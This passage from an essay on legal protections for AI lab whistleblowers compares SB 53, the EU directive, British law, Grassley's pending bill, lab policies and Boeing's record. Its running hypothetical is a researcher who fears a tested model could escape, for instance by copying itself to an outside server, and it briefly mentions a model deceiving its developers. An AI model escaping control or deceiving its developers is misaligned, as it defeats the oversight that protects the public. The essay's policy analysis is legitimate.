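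If the researcher does fear a catastrophe, SB 53 protects the conversation with the manager. It also protects a report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but not one to an independent evaluator or a journalist. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court to stop it, and recover legal fees. The burden of proof is like AIR21's, so the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the lab's decision.

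Other state laws would help less. California's general whistleblower statute protects far more employees, but only when they report lawbreaking. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states' laws have the same limit, though New York's is an exception.

### Europe

The European Union adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and concerns a breach. A breach can include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without strictly violating it.

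This would give a researcher in the lab's Dublin office a better argument than the researcher in San Francisco has. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring signs of a possible escape may breach it. The lab could reply that it was still testing the model, since the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

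A worker can report to the company, a national authority, or the EU's AI Office, which has its own whistleblowing channel. The directive also protects workers who go public, including to the press, if an official report has produced no appropriate action, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or to someone hiding the evidence. Talking to an evaluator normally counts as neither an official report nor a public disclosure. But companies may hire an outside body to run their reporting channel, so a lab could make the evaluator an official recipient.

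Under the EU directive, if a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it had another good reason. This is easier for workers than AIR21, which requires them to show first that the report contributed to the harm. But the directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so the San Francisco researcher probably can't use it against a US employer.

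Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where EU law no longer applies. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who speak up if they reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting it is in the public interest. It applies even if nobody has broken a law. The Act can also protect disclosures to journalists, under stricter conditions. A tester in London may therefore have clearer protection than one doing the same job for Google in California.

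### The bills in Congress

Congress has usually written whistleblower laws for one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places Senator Chuck Grassley's bill in a series of these laws, from nuclear energy in 1978 through AIR21. Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Its text uses AIR21's procedure and burdens of proof.

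The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with power to fix the problem, a regulator, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. It would protect reports of federal lawbreaking or of a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

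Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an inappropriate response. They say no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement. The employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company mishandled it, and the company could defend itself by pointing to a superficial response.

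This wording might not protect the researcher's first conversation with the manager about the model. The lab hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so if the manager fires the researcher that afternoon, the lab could argue that the researcher had reported only a danger, not a failure to respond to it. A judge might reject such an unfair reading, but deleting the words would remove the risk. Once the manager has ignored the warning for a month, the report to the regulator is more likely to be protected. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so the researcher would not have to prove that the lab's response was inadequate.

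The researcher might avoid this problem by using another part of the bill, which protects reports of security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means". If the model copied itself to an outside server, a stranger could acquire it. The bill protects these reports even if the company didn't mishandle the lapse.

A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages including legal fees. If the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide, the worker could take the case to a federal jury. AIR21 has no such option. If it did, John Barnett could have asked for a jury trial in the summer of 2017. His case was still unresolved when he died in 2024.

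The bill also gives workers six years to sue, or three years from discovering the relevant facts, whichever ends first. Workers can't safely rely on these limits, because they can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and AIR21's procedure gives them 90 days to do that.

Two other parts of the bill respond to what happened at OpenAI. One would prevent contracts from waiving the rights the bill creates. The other would ban discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a lab from excluding a former employee from a share sale for reporting a danger to a regulator. But Gitau and colleagues note that the bill doesn't mention equity, and courts haven't settled whether lost unvested shares count as back pay. They cite self-reported figures suggesting that an Anthropic engineer's median pay is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Doubling only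 the cash would restore roughly the engineer's ordinary pay. Gitau and colleagues also want protection for foreign employees, who may lose the right to stay in the United States if the lab withdraws its sponsorship.

The Senate bill went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions in May 2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* recorded no further action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

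That route has been difficult too. According to POGO (2026), a government watchdog, the House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but a 50–46 vote failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor. Negotiators may therefore start from the Senate committee's text alone, and would have to add the whistleblower protections if it doesn't already contain them. In early December they had still not published a compromise, The Jerusalem Post reported in *US-Israel defense, intelligence proposals likely to be dropped from NDAA*.

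The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft from 2026, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues thought Grassley's bill was stronger, mainly because it covers dangers that break no law, so the researcher would probably have less protection under the draft. The draft has not become law either, and attention has moved to newer bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) named three serious proposals on 4 December, and the draft was not among them.

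All three would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the labs, so the researcher would have an official nearby who understood the test. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws, possibly including SB 53. A bill like that could leave AI workers worse off unless it replaced the protections it removed.

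Not every safety group makes whistleblower protection a top priority. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders with its minimum demands for an AI law, such as binding standards and independent audits. It mentioned whistleblower protection only afterwards, among other measures it said deserved attention.

### Evaluators and journalists

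The table shows where the researcher's protection would end if he or she met each rule's conditions.

| Rule | What the worker must reasonably believe | Manager or regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21, for an aviation worker | The company violated an aviation safety rule | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 | There is a catastrophic danger, or the lab violated SB 53 | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
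| EU directive, for a worker in the EU | The lab breached the AI Act | Protected | Usually not protected | Protected in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | The lab broke federal law, mishandled a substantial and specific danger, or left AI open to theft | Protected, though perhaps not for a first warning to a manager | Not protected | Not protected |

In the United States, the researcher loses protection at the third conversation, the one with the evaluator. The law treats it much like a leak to a stranger, even though the evaluator may understand the model better than anyone at a regulator. It would be safer to tell the regulator and suggest that it call the evaluator.

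Evaluators have a similar problem if they find something themselves. They work for their own organization, often under a partnership with the lab instead of a paid contract. Gitau and colleagues argue that Grassley's bill therefore wouldn't protect them against the lab. Suppose an evaluator tells a regulator that the lab left the worst results out of a safety report. The lab could end the partnership or press the organization to take the evaluator off the project. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a lab's non-public system under a written agreement with the lab.

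SB 53's whistleblower section covers only employees, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended legal safe harbours for evaluators as well as protection for whistleblowers. This gap will affect more people as outside evaluation grows. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House promising independent external auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The government has since given them until 31 December to hire some, according to Hashim and colleagues. California also set up a system for certifying evaluators.

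For disclosures to journalists, Gitau and colleagues propose conditions close to the EU's. They say that letting employees take a warning straight to the public is unprecedented in the United States, which is roughly true of private companies, but federal employees have had some protection for years. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that staff shortages had made a parkway near the capital more dangerous. Her agency fired her. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the law protected her statement about the parkway, and she got her job back the following year.

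### What the labs promise

A lab can promise employees more protection than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* now covers serious dangers even when no rule has been broken, so a researcher could use it without having to predict 50 deaths. The policy forbids retaliation, but it doesn't let employees take confidential information to an evaluator or a journalist unless the law already protects them for doing so.

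The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy. They could take complaints about that executive to the board. The company promised to protect people who reported a breach, and repeated its promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither promise allowed anyone to reveal confidential information.

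A channel for reporting breaches of a company's policy covers less when the company weakens the policy. Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. An employee who thinks it should halt can no longer report its failure to do so as a breach of that pledge.

Google's general code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff and forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. A London tester who feared that a model might escape, but knew of no violation, would have a better claim under British law than under the code.

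SB 53 has turned some of these promises into duties for large developers. They must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. They must also share the reports and their responses with directors at least quarterly. This should make it harder for a manager to suppress a warning about a catastrophe. For lesser dangers, employees still depend on company policy, which the company interprets and can rewrite.

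### The case for wider protection, and the objections

The main argument for protecting reports of lawful dangers is that legislators can't write rules about problems they haven't heard of. Senator Chris Coons's office (2025) quoted him as saying he had long worried about how much more tech companies know about their products' risks than regulators do. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a lab that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who reported it to the government in confidence might have no remedy if dismissed. Similarly, nobody was sure whether the file-sharing service Napster was legal when it began in 1999, and by the time the courts had decided, other sites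 were using slightly different technology.

Bullock and Arnold also point out that such a law places little burden on companies. A lab could still launch its model, and would only be barred from punishing the person who reported the danger. Libertarian-minded commentators, including the investor Martin Casado, had reacted favourably to an earlier version of SB 53.

Companies can reasonably worry about trade secrets, since a law that protected any disclosure to anyone could let an angry employee give a model's design to a rival and call it a safety warning. This objection is stronger against protecting conversations with competitors than against protecting reports to regulators. But regulators can leak too, and Grassley's bill would let employees go to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, most of whose offices have no secure way to store details of an unreleased model. Congress could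 reduce this risk by naming a few offices to receive technical reports, with staff who know how to protect them. Employees could still tell other members that a danger existed without explaining how to exploit it.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees. Judges have been interpreting it for decades, so companies have guidance on a standard that may sound too vague to follow. In Chambers's case, the court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. If the researcher has found a hole in the test environment and the lab plans to run the model there again on Thursday, the warning is strong on all three factors. A warning that some model might deceive its developers in 2029 is weak on the first two. Bullock and Arnold expect Grassley's bill to leave highly speculative warnings like that one unprotected.

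That is a serious limitation, because much of what worries AI safety researchers is speculative in this sense. A broader standard would protect warnings about it, but might also cover nearly every disagreement about strategy. A lab would then risk a lawsuit if it reassigned a researcher who spent half the week arguing against the next launch. The narrower standard seems a sensible first step, as long as nobody assumes it protects warnings about superintelligence in general.

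All of these laws protect employees who make a reasonable mistake. They need to, because an employee who had to be certain would usually wait too long. False alarms take up investigators' time, but if a regulator received 200 reports a year and each took three days to check, it would need only two or three full-time investigators, a small cost compared with that of a serious accident. A greater danger is that busy officials start ignoring reports, so a law that encourages people to come forward should also fund staff to read the reports.

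Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation if a lab punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California does under some of its labour laws. This would help an employee who rarely complains. But safety staff who report dangers every month would always be within 90 days of their last report, so the lab would have to rebut the presumption whatever its reason for dismissing them.

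### Boeing's record under these rules

By 2022, Boeing engineers had most of the protections AI whistleblowers are asking for. Boeing launched its Speak Up reporting program in 2019. In 2020, Congress extended AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law, and banned interference with authorized representatives, the employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA tightened its own policies in 2022. In 2023, two authorized representatives who had won an argument with their managers received identical negative performance reviews.

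When one of them complained through Speak Up, Boeing's labor relations staff told him, according to the union, that its managers' conduct met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation. A bad review is easier to defend than a dismissal because it depends on a manager's opinion of someone's work. The expert panel had heard about similarly quiet penalties, including from employees who didn't get an expected pay rise after raising safety concerns.

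The union's director of strategic development, Rich Plunkett, said it was fighting retaliation cases "on a regular basis", though he has a reason to emphasize them. But even if Boeing did not retaliate in this case, as it says, its 2022 survey suggests that many representatives still feared retaliation after the new law passed.

The 2022 policies made some difference. They required Boeing to report the complaint to the FAA because it suggested interference with an authorized representative, and the FAA opened its own investigation. If an AI lab gave two safety testers bad reviews after a similar argument, no US agency would automatically receive a report, and the testers would have to find a lawyer.
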